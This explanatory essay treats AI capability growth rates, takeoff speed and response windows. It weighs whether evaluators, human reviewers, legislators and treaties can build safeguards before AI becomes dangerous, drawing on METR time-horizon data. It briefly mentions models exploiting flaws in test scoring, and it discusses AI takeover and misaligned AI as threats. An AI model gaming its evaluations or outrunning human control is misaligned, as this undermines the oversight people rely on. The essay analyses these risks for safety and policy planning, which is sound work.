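# The Rate and the Timing of AI Capability Growth in Safety Arguments

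## Arrival date, growth rate and acceleration

Arguments about the risks of advanced AI depend on both when a dangerous capability will arrive and how fast AI capabilities will be growing when it does. People often confuse the two, and the field's vocabulary makes this easy. For example, "slow takeoff" sounds like a prediction that powerful AI is a long way off, but most researchers who use the phrase mean something else.

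The distinction matters in practice because safeguards take time to build. Officials or engineers who notice a worrying capability must confirm what they have seen, choose a response and carry it out before the danger arrives. The arrival date alone does not show how much time they will have between the warning and the danger. Much of the current disagreement about AI risk is about the length of that interval.

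### One curve and two levels

A hypothetical graph plots some measure of AI capability against calendar time, and its rising curve crosses two levels. Level A is a clear warning, where AI can do something alarming enough that a reasonable government or company would see the need to act. At level B, AI is dangerous. For biological weapons, A might be a model that gets a trained biologist past one difficult laboratory step, and B a model that gets a novice through the whole process.

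The *arrival date* of a capability is the calendar date on which AI first reaches a stated level. The *growth rate* is the slope of the curve, or how much the measure rises per unit of time. *Acceleration* is an increase in the growth rate. The *response window* is the time between the arrival dates of A and B.

A society's *response time* is how long it needs to detect a change, decide what to do and put a safeguard in place. Its *head start* is the safeguards and knowledge it has built before dangerous capabilities arrive. If its response time is longer than its response window, it has to rely on its head start.

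If the slope is constant, the arithmetic is simple:

response window = (B − A) ÷ growth rate

Suppose B is 100 points above A on some index. At 25 points a year, the window between them is four years, and at 200 points a year it is six months. If growth accelerates, the window is shorter than a planner at A would expect from the initial rate. For example, if the index rises 25 points in the first year after A, 50 in the second, and climbs at 100 points a year in the third, it reaches B in two and a quarter years instead of the four that the planner would expect.

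An arrival date means little without a stated level of capability, and forecasts vary widely in the level they use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same definition moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. Forecasts made by several methods have since shifted earlier, but they still depend on definitions, which Sarma and colleagues find explain some but not all of the disagreement.

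### Four trajectories

The following dates are illustrations and not forecasts.

| Trajectory | Level A (clear warning) | Level B (danger) | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and gradual | Start of 2027 | Start of 2031 | 4 years |
| Early and steep | Start of 2027 | Middle of 2027 | 6 months |
| Late and gradual | Start of 2035 | Start of 2039 | 4 years |
| Late and steep | Middle of 2038 | Start of 2039 | 6 months |

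Both late trajectories reach danger at the start of 2039. A forecast of "dangerous AI in 2039" would be right for both, but it would omit whether the world has four years to respond, as on the gradual trajectory, or six months, as on the steep one. If the response takes two years, the safeguard is ready two years before the danger arrives on the gradual trajectories and eighteen months after it on the steep ones, whether the danger arrives in 2031 or 2039.

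The one advantage of the late and steep trajectory over the early ones is that people have eleven and a half more years to build a head start before level A. This doesn't settle how much they could achieve in those years with no clear warning to work from.

At the start of 2037 on the late and gradual trajectory, AI passed the warning level two years ago and the world is halfway through its window to respond. On the late and steep trajectory, there has been no clear warning yet. AI therefore looks more alarming in 2037 in the world with more time to respond, even though both worlds have the same arrival date. This is a large part of why the terminology confuses people.

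### The problem of units

The examples so far have used "points" on an index, but a point has no agreed definition. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 instalment of an online reading group, illustrated the problem with computers. A computer that calculates twice as many square roots as another in the same time could be called twice as smart, or it could be called smarter by a fixed amount because it can predict the weather a fixed number of days farther ahead. Both measures are sensible, and they give curves of different shapes.

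Take an index that rises tenfold every year, and rewrite it in two ways.

| Year | Raw index | Logarithm of the index | Square root of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 | 2.00 |

The raw index gains 9 points in the first year and 9,000 in the fourth. Its logarithm (the number of tenfold increases so far) gains one point every year. The square root of the logarithm gains less each year than the year before. All three columns rank the same systems in the same order on the same dates, but growth accelerates in the first, is steady in the second and slows in the third.

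If a capability measure C is rescaled to g(C), where g is any smooth, strictly rising function, the new slope is g′(C) × C′ and the new acceleration is g′(C) × C″ + g″(C) × (C′)². The second term depends on the curvature of g. If it has the opposite sign to the first term and is larger in magnitude, the acceleration changes sign, so "AI progress is accelerating" can be true on one scale and false on another.

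Rescaling the index does not change the dates. If level A is 10 on the raw index and level B is 10,000, the curve crosses them in years 1 and 4. On the logarithmic scale the levels become 1 and 4, but the curve still crosses them in the same years. The window is three years in every column. Rescaling also preserves one comparison of slopes. If two trajectories pass through the same level, rescaling multiplies both slopes there by the same factor, so a trajectory that is twice as steep as another at that level stays twice as steep. Rescaling can change how this year's slope compares with last year's on a single trajectory, because the two slopes belong to different levels.

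This makes the response window the safer quantity to argue about, although it can still depend on how an index is weighted. Rescaling an index keeps systems in the same order, but reweighting it may not. If an index starts to count programming more heavily and biology less, different models can rank highest, and the crossing dates may move. Defining A and B as things AI can do, rather than as scores, avoids this problem. People may still disagree about which levels matter, but the disagreement will be about AI's abilities and not the index. Growth rates are still useful as evidence, because before B arrives the only way to estimate the window is to project some measure forward.

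### Three common measures

*Effective compute* is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer who uses ten times the computation, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, raises effective compute twentyfold. Effective compute measures inputs, so it needs a further account of how capability responds to them. Researchers usually count it on a logarithmic scale, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

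A *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half the tasks that take such a person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. It is far from obvious that going from one hour to two is the same size of step in capability as going from 100 hours to 101.

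The research organisation Epoch AI produces the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. This lets researchers compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The AI developer Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. The size of a point on such an index is a convention, so a straight-line trend in scores depends on both the models and that convention.

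### How "takeoff" got its meanings

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it at length in what became known as the Foom debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later sorted the possibilities into three categories in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days.

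Bostrom also offered a formula, set out in *Superintelligence 6*, in which the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow as AI began to do most of the work of improving itself, thought recalcitrance would probably fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The formula has the units problem because its left-hand side is a slope of "intelligence". The three takeoff categories avoid this problem because they are lengths of time between two levels, but those levels are vague. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous.

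Later writers used the same terms for different lengths of time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe a slow takeoff as taking years or decades. In the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, "slow" means improvement over months or years, which Bostrom called moderate. An eighteen-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by CeSIA's.

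*Takeoff speeds*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, there should be an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas at a more familiar 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. So even the "slow" scenario contains an economic boom with no precedent at world scale, followed by a faster one. Christiano contrasted this with a fast scenario in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

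Anyone with the output figures could check afterwards whether this definition had been met. But output can hide a gradual change in the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stays at 100. Total output rises by about 1% in the first year, 9% in the second, 82% in the third and 450% in the fourth. Anyone who watched only the total would see two fairly ordinary years and then an upheaval, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

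Yudkowsky raises a more basic objection in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written commentary on Christiano's essay followed by a conversation. He predicts that growth will stay near 5% a year until AI kills everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth for economists to record. In that case, the doubling test would give the result "fast" only if the destruction of the world counted as a rise in output.

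Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, addressed the confusion by splitting takeoff into two concepts. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, *capabilities takeoff* is how quickly AI systems improve around human level, and *impact takeoff* is how quickly their effect on the world grows. The AI-driven economy in the invented example has a steady takeoff in one sense and an abrupt one in the other. Davidson measures capabilities takeoff from when AI *can* do 20% of the economy's work, with each task weighted by its share of 2022 output, to when it can do all of it. A system counts once it can do the work, even if firms leave it unused for years.

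Davidson measures the time between two named levels, and the slides describe the 20% starting point as arbitrary. They also list doubling times at several points before full automation. In the median run of Davidson's model, the doubling time for the quality of AI software falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 2.4 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before, and 0.2 years in the final year. Doubling times need no starting level, and they give acceleration a definite meaning, because the doubling time is constant in ordinary exponential growth and shrinks when growth accelerates.

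### Slow, late and continuous

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) recalled having long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that took more calendar time than a fast takeoff. Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and a late one, and Raemon blamed the confusion on this coincidence. Raemon warned that policymakers new to the subject would make the same mistake, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements.

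A slow takeoff could even bring powerful AI sooner. Raemon leaned towards this view because in a smooth takeoff each generation of AI helps build the next, whereas a sharp takeoff implies that AI contributed little to AI research until near the end. A commenter on Raemon's post replied that a smooth takeoff might take longer if the gains compound only in its later stages. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander went further than Raemon, writing that the "slow" takeoff curve is higher than the fast one at every point.

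That holds if both curves end at the same place on the same date, like the two trajectories that reach danger in 2039. Yudkowsky rejects that premise. The date at which superintelligence comes within reach depends on how intelligence scales, which the two sides dispute. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that the slow curve should begin to climb a little before the fast one peaks, and peak later. Scott Alexander's picture is geometrically sound, but it cannot show which world would reach superintelligence first.

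Arrival date and takeoff speed are better thought of as two axes. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, laid them out as a two-by-two matrix, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) coming soon or late and the takeoff after it slow or fast. He wrote that many at the company thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. Distinct axes can still be linked. Altman reasoned that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, partly because it leaves less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that a developer could suddenly put to use. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which reconstructs the case without fully endorsing it, grants that a late arrival with a slow takeoff would be even safer if it were possible. A reader replied that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff,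 because the technology mostly determines the speed.

Continuous growth can be fast, though people hear "continuous" as "slow". A continuous curve has no jumps, but it can be nearly vertical. Christiano's essay argued that before incredibly powerful AI there will be AI that is merely very powerful. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky agrees that some such precursor will exist and asks how much earlier. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. Continuous growth means that AI passes through every level between two levels of capability, but it sets no minimum on how long this takes.

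Davidson's model assumes that capabilities improve continuously, but the length of takeoff varies widely with its inputs. The model divides a "difficulty gap" (the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can perform 20% of tasks to AI that can perform 100%) by the speed at which developers cross it. In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the median case has a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude and a speed of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about three years. A gap of one order of magnitude crossed at two a year gives six months, and a gap of eight crossed at half an order a year gives sixteen years. Davidson called these conclusions very tentative, and the inputs are now several years old. Still, capabilities improve continuously in all three cases, and the longest takeoff is 32 times the length of the shortest.

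Renaming does not fix the problem, and some commenters on Raemon's post thought "smooth" would also mislead, because a smooth takeoff could be very short. One suggested "long duration" and "short duration" but admitted the phrases were clumsy. Another preferred to drop the paired labels, fix a start and an end, and estimate the time between them in numbers. The interval this commenter cared most about is a response window in which A is "wakeup", when AI becomes capable enough that senior government people notice what is coming, and B is the arrival of AI systems that could take over the world if they tried.

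## The case that growth rate decides whether safeguards keep up

A decade ago, people who disagreed about the dangers of AI often disagreed about when AGI would arrive. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that differences in timelines no longer explain much. Even people who doubt that AI threatens humanity now often expect AGI within five or ten years, but they and the people who worry about AI still disagree widely about how great the danger is and what governments should do. Cotra thinks the two groups expect different takeoff speeds.

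To isolate the effect of speed, Cotra fixes the date, supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the pace people managed over the past two decades, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research leads within months to vastly superhuman AI, which then takes only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow" view, the feedback loop also needs automated physical production, so the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics hold a third view, on which AI speeds research up modestly, or only keeps it from stagnating, and no takeoff follows.

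Much of the policy argument depends on which view is right. A country six months ahead in AI has a useful commercial advantage if technology keeps its ordinary pace, but it can probably impose its will on everyone else if those six months produce the equivalent of centuries of weapons research. Cotra argues for slowing down on the same basis, because it might give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with the technology of 2200.

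Cotra presents the diagnosis of the sceptics as a suspicion, unsupported by a survey. Part of the disagreement may also be about definitions. Cotra notes that people with the very shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to mean a milder kind of AGI, which leaves more progress to be made afterwards and makes their expected takeoff look longer. But the thought experiment doesn't depend on who holds which view, since all three views share an arrival date and still imply very different dangers.

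### The arithmetic of a delayed response

Suppose that a safeguard's response time, from detection through decision to implementation, is *t* months, and that some measure of capability doubles every *d* months. By the time the safeguard is ready, capability has multiplied by

2^(t/d)

The formula does not include the calendar date, so a warning in 2027 and one in 2037 lead to the same multiple if the response time and doubling time are the same.

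| Response time | Capability doubles every 7 months | Capability doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10.8 times |
| 24 months | 10.8 times | 116 times |

Halving the doubling time has the same effect as doubling the response time, which is to square the factor by which the time horizon grows before a safeguard is in place. Suppose a model has a time horizon of five hours when the alarm is raised, and the safeguard takes a year. At the slower pace, models will have a horizon of about 16 hours, or two working days, by the time the safeguard is in place. At the faster pace, the horizon will be 54 hours, well over a working week.

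If capability doubles every *d* months and the dangerous level is *k* times the warning level, the response window is d × log₂(k) months. With danger at eight times the warning level, the window is 21 months if capability doubles every seven months, and ten and a half months if it doubles every three and a half. A response that takes twelve months would be ready nine months early in the first case and six weeks late in the second.

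The three-month row matters for any developer that tests its models once a quarter. A model that was just under the warning level at one test could be 1.35 or 1.8 times that level by the next. If a test comes three months late and deciding on and implementing a response takes another year, the total delay is 15 months, and capability multiplies by 4.4 or 19.5 in that time.

Both doubling times are close to ones the nonprofit METR has measured for time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the time horizon by about 3.6, 6.9 and 17. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the same update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) took up a sizable share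 of computing budgets.

These rates are more sensitive to the choice of tasks than to uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves were much less robust. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

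A multiple of the time horizon also doesn't translate directly into a multiple of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, equal multiples were closer to equal steps in difficulty. So the formula is a reasonable guide to how far recent models move along METR's scale during a delay, but it can't show how much more dangerous they become.

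### Evaluators

Running an existing test on a new model is fairly quick. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day. In practice, the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check the runs in which a model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring.

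Outside testers may need longer. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. In four weeks, capability grows by about 10% at the slower pace and 20% at the faster one. Evaluators who already have a suitable test could handle either increase.

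Evaluators run into trouble when they need a new set of tasks. METR released *Time Horizon 1.1* ten months after its original measurements. The new version increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those long tasks. Even so, METR reported that the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. On May 8, 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

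The next big update came on November 20, 196 days after the notice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also wrote in the title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". At METR's long-run rate, the time horizon doubles in exactly 196 days. At the rate since 2024, it would have grown about 4.6 times while METR was preparing tasks long enough to measure it.

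Developers sometimes release a model before outsiders can build the test they want. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic recorded this in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment, though others did test it.

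If AI could build the tests, response times would shrink as capabilities grew, and faster growth would be less of a problem. In the extreme case, *t* would fall in proportion to *d* and the multiple would stay the same. METR has asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

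This is one exercise at one organisation, and future models may do better. But reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in deciding what a safety test should measure. If this pattern holds, AI will improve faster at the tasks evaluators need to measure than at helping to measure them. It could also help evaluators, because any dangerous capability that depends on the same sort of judgement should grow more slowly than METR's headline trend.

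### People who oversee AI work

Many companies plan to keep a person "in the loop" to approve what AI does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a global catastrophe, lists what such a reviewer needs: usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval is mostly a formality.

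As AI capability grows, it first strains the time of reviewers. In METR's procedure, for example, a day's worth of AI runs turns into a week or two of calendar time, partly because people have to check them. METR also reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully.

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. A reviewer can then check 16 five-hour tasks in an eight-hour day. A year later, at the slower pace, the tasks are 16 hours long and the reviewer can check about five a day. At the faster pace, they are 54 hours long and the reviewer can check one or two. A company that gives its AI the same number of tasks would need 3.3 times as many reviewers at the slower pace or 10.8 times as many at the faster one, and would have to recruit and train them within the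 year. More likely, people will approve work they have not properly read.

Sienicki and Sienicki reply that nobody has to check every action. A company can limit what the AI is permitted to do, automate the routine checks and send people only the decisions with serious consequences. This is surely better than hiring ten times as many reviewers. But designing and testing the new arrangement also takes time, and the company must revisit it when the AI starts doing a kind of work that the checks don't cover.

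### Law and diplomacy

Legislatures respond far more slowly than evaluators. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise allows several years for the US Congress to act in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. For a law that takes two years, the formula gives a multiple of about 11 at the slower pace and 116 at the faster one.

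A rule can also go out of date while officials are still writing it. Some current rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers have since found they can improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question, and a threshold based on training computation may not account for this.

Legislators also start late, often for a good reason. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. If legislators spend six more months gathering evidence, they will face AI that is 1.8 times as capable at the slower pace and 3.3 times as capable at the faster one. Waiting is therefore riskier when growth is faster, even if the evidence is equally poor at both paces.

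Diplomacy can be slower still. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to extend their talks on autonomous weapons for two more years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they are to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, and that a seven-country proposal to start negotiating a rulebook failed. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said afterwards that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that requires consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

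The Geneva talks are good evidence that international responses can be very slow, but weaker evidence that the growth rate decides the outcome. Campaigners blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for blocking stronger language, and ABC News describes those countries as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. Slower growth gives willing governments more time to finish, but these countries would still have had that motive if the technology had advanced at half the speed.

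The response time *t* can also shorten when people are alarmed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mention in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the Trump administration reacted to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model despite its earlier hands-off stance. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations and incident reporting. Rapid capability growth might even frighten governments into deciding sooner, though it would do less to speed up drafting a workable rule or building an agency to enforce it.

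### The cost of adjusting quickly

Economists have a related argument that applies even when nothing goes catastrophically wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of a transition rise with its speed. They give the example of the "China Shock", the surge of Chinese imports that displaced many American manufacturing workers, which some economists believe was so costly partly because it happened fast.

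Suppose, for example, that an occupation has to shrink by 30%, and that 3% of the original workforce retires or leaves each year. Over ten years, employers can make the whole reduction by not replacing the people who leave. Over two years, departures account for only 6%, and employers have to dismiss the other 24%. The occupation ends up the same size in both cases, and the arithmetic is the same whether the change begins in 2027 or 2037.

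Cunningham and colleagues extend the point to institutions. Regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag behind a rapid acceleration, and political elites might gain a temporary surge of power and use it to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. Such capture would be worse than an ordinary delay because the damage could outlast the period of fast growth. Sudden gains in capability would also leave less time to put in place safeguards against misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend.

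These are short qualitative arguments at the end of a paper whose models address a different question, how AI could speed up AI research. The paper does not estimate how steeply the costs rise. The arguments also concern a self-sustaining acceleration, which the paper's own rough calculation suggests had not begun. The labour-market point seems the firmest, since it needs only a change that outpaces normal turnover.

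### When a slow response is good enough

There is a gap in the argument between "capability grows a lot before the response is ready" and "the safeguards fail". Sienicki and Sienicki are careful about this step. They write the *capability–control gap* as

G = C_AI − C_control

where C_AI stands for the consequential things AI can do and C_control for people's capacity to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. A response that takes longer than the interval between changes is a different matter. It is a mismatch in timing, and it does not prove that the gap is widening.

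In an invented example, a developer updates its model every two months, and each update adds 5 points to what the safeguards must handle. Revising the safeguards takes a year, six times as long as the interval between updates. If each revision adds 30 points of protection, it offsets that year's updates. The demands on the safeguards grow by up to 30 points before the revision arrives, so the safeguards hold throughout if they began with more than 30 points to spare. If updates come twice as fast, the developer needs twice the margin and twice as much protection from each annual revision. Faster growth makes it harder for safeguards to keep up, but the example doesn't imply a rate beyond which they can't.

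The example assumes that capability and control can be measured on the same scale. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that no such scale exists, and that the choice of units and weights would affect both the size of the gap and how fast it appeared to grow. This seriously limits the whole case. METR's doubling times measure growth in capability, but nobody has a comparable series for control. AI may well be outpacing control, but a steep capability curve is not enough to establish that.

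A gap between AI capabilities and safeguards may already be unsafe even if it stays constant. For example, if a company gave an AI system control of a power grid with no way to stop it, a halt in AI progress would not make the arrangement acceptable.

Sienicki and Sienicki give several reasons why a slow response might be good enough. One is that existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. If a company's AI systems have no access to its bank account, it doesn't matter much that a newer system is better at moving money. Rules that limit what a system can access should stay effective longer than rules tied to a test score or an amount of training computation. They can still fail if the new capability lets a system get around them, such as skill at breaking into computers.

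A developer can also hold a model back until the safeguards are ready. This extends the response window to fit the response time, so the growth rate hardly matters. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and that countries face a similar pressure. They also note that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than the public can use. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but it does less about risks that arise inside the company while its own staff are using it.

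If a safeguard works until capability reaches *m* times its present level, its margin is *m* and it lasts d × log₂(m) months, where d is the doubling time in months. A safeguard with a fourfold margin lasts 14 months at the slower pace and seven at the faster one, and each further doubling of the margin adds only one more doubling time. A wide margin can therefore make up for a slow response, but faster growth uses it up sooner. People also have to build the margin in advance, by writing rules before they need them or preparing tests that no current model can pass. The arrival date does matter here, because a later warning leaves them more time for that work, if they do it.

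## The case that preparation time and an early start still matter

However fast AI capabilities grow, the arrival date matters, partly because a later date leaves more time to prepare before any warning. A more contentious argument is that the date also affects how fast capabilities grow. OpenAI's leaders once thought an early arrival would make takeoff slower, while the research organisation Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AI arrives later.

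### Research that takes a fixed number of years

If takeoff lasts N years, and the research that would make very powerful AI safe takes N + 1, the research finishes a year too late. This is true even if N is large, so gradual growth alone doesn't guarantee enough time.

The argument assumes that some research has to happen in sequence. A team that needs the result of one experiment to design the next gains little from hiring a second team. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* applies the same point to capabilities research, where doubling the talent less than doubles the progress because people duplicate each other's work and can't do every part at once. Results also take time to spread. Mathematicians may accept a new proof within months, but geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics. A method for building AI safely protects people only once every developer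 with a large enough computer understands and uses it.

A research programme like this doesn't need a warning before it can start, so whether it finishes in time depends on when danger arrives, not on how steeply capability grows. If a ten-year programme begins at the start of 2027, it finishes at the start of 2037, two years before danger arrives on both of the late trajectories described earlier, including the steep one. On the early and gradual trajectory, danger arrives at the start of 2031, six years before the programme finishes, so for this kind of work the late and steep trajectory is safer.

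An early answer is especially valuable if it would change what companies build. If researchers proved that nobody could make AI safe with today's methods, developers would have to switch to others, which would be much easier before they had built an industry on the old ones.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks the necessary work will take a long time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that getting the risk very low would take "many years of slowdown". The group doesn't believe researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI speeding up the safety research. In July the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, judge that a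 one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

These are judgements by people who have thought about the problem a great deal, but nobody knows how to measure how long unfinished research will take. AI might also shorten it by more than the group expects. That seems most likely for steps that consist of thinking or programming, and less likely for watching how a system behaves over a year or persuading governments to act.

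Some safety research may have to wait until the systems it concerns exist. Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is generally true, an early start can't complete all the research, because some of it can begin only when takeoff does. Work on theory, training researchers and drafting laws can start earlier, though some of it may turn out to address the wrong kind of AI.

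### How long a head start lasts

A small model shows how preparation and speed fit together. Suppose safeguards begin H points ahead of what they have to handle. They improve by s points a month, while capabilities grow by r points a month. After t months the remaining margin is

H + st − rt

If r is greater than s, the margin reaches zero after H ÷ (r − s) months and protection fails. If r never exceeds s, the head start never runs out. The table uses s = 2.

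| Capability growth per month (r) | Head start of 12 points | Head start of 24 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | Never runs out | Never runs out |
| 2.5 | 24 months | 48 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 6 months |

Doubling the head start doubles the time at any growth rate, but the extra time is much shorter when growth is fast. Each additional point of preparation adds a month when r is 3 and about a week when r is 6. At the faster rate, society would need a head start of 48 points to get the same twelve months.

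The arrival date matters because it affects H, the head start. Suppose people add a quarter of a point a month before there is any clear warning. They build a head start of 12 points in four years, and if AI arrives four years later, they can build another 12. Those extra 12 points give them twelve more months of protection at r = 3, or three more months at r = 6. If they do nothing with the extra four years, they get no extra protection.

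Slowing capability growth helps most when capabilities are growing only slightly faster than safeguards. If safeguards start 12 points ahead, cutting the capability growth rate r from 3 to 2.5 adds a year of protection, while cutting it from 6 to 5.5 adds less than two weeks.

The model leaves out a lot. It puts capabilities and safeguards on a single scale that, as Sienicki and Sienicki stressed, doesn't exist. It keeps both rates constant, although capability growth may accelerate. In the model, safeguards improve a little every month, but a sequential research programme may produce nothing until it is finished. Old safeguards may also stop working against new kinds of AI, so a head start can shrink unnoticed. A margin of zero means only that the safeguards no longer cover everything AI can do, and whether disaster follows depends on what AI does with the capabilities they don't cover.

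The model also treats s and r as independent, although more capable AI may speed up safety research too. Altman wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase, but in the model that ratio, s/r, has to reach one before the head start runs out. If it rises only from 0.2 to 0.6, the margin still shrinks.

### OpenAI's 2023 case for an early arrival

Altman's planning statement favoured an early arrival of AGI with a slow takeoff, partly because of *compute overhang*. Suppose hardware gets cheaper every year but developers don't find the method for building AGI until late. They can then run AGI immediately on an enormous stock of chips, and capabilities jump. If they instead build the most powerful AI that the hardware allows at each stage, every further step has to wait for more chips.

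The statement also said that short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination". In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier. Most were Western, and their leaders at least acknowledged the risks. The companies also needed so much computing power that they could hardly work in secret. Supporters of an early arrival expected these conditions for coordination to worsen over time.

The last step is the claim that time is worth more during takeoff than before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems, legislators can respond to things they can see, and the public can get used to AI. Suppose that faster development now removes twelve months before takeoff and makes takeoff six months longer. The gain offsets the loss if a month during takeoff is worth two months before it. But research that takes a fixed number of years is worse off, because the total time available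 has fallen by six months, so anyone who finds the sequential argument convincing should be wary of this one.

In *Sam Altman*, a LessWrong discussion of the statement at the time, one commenter challenged the idea that short timelines mean *less* overhang, since developers still had plenty of room to use more computing power. Another replied that if nobody worked on AGI for ten years, hardware might improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first commenter was using "overhang" to mean the extra computing power that developers could already buy, while the second meant computing power that builds up while research stands still.

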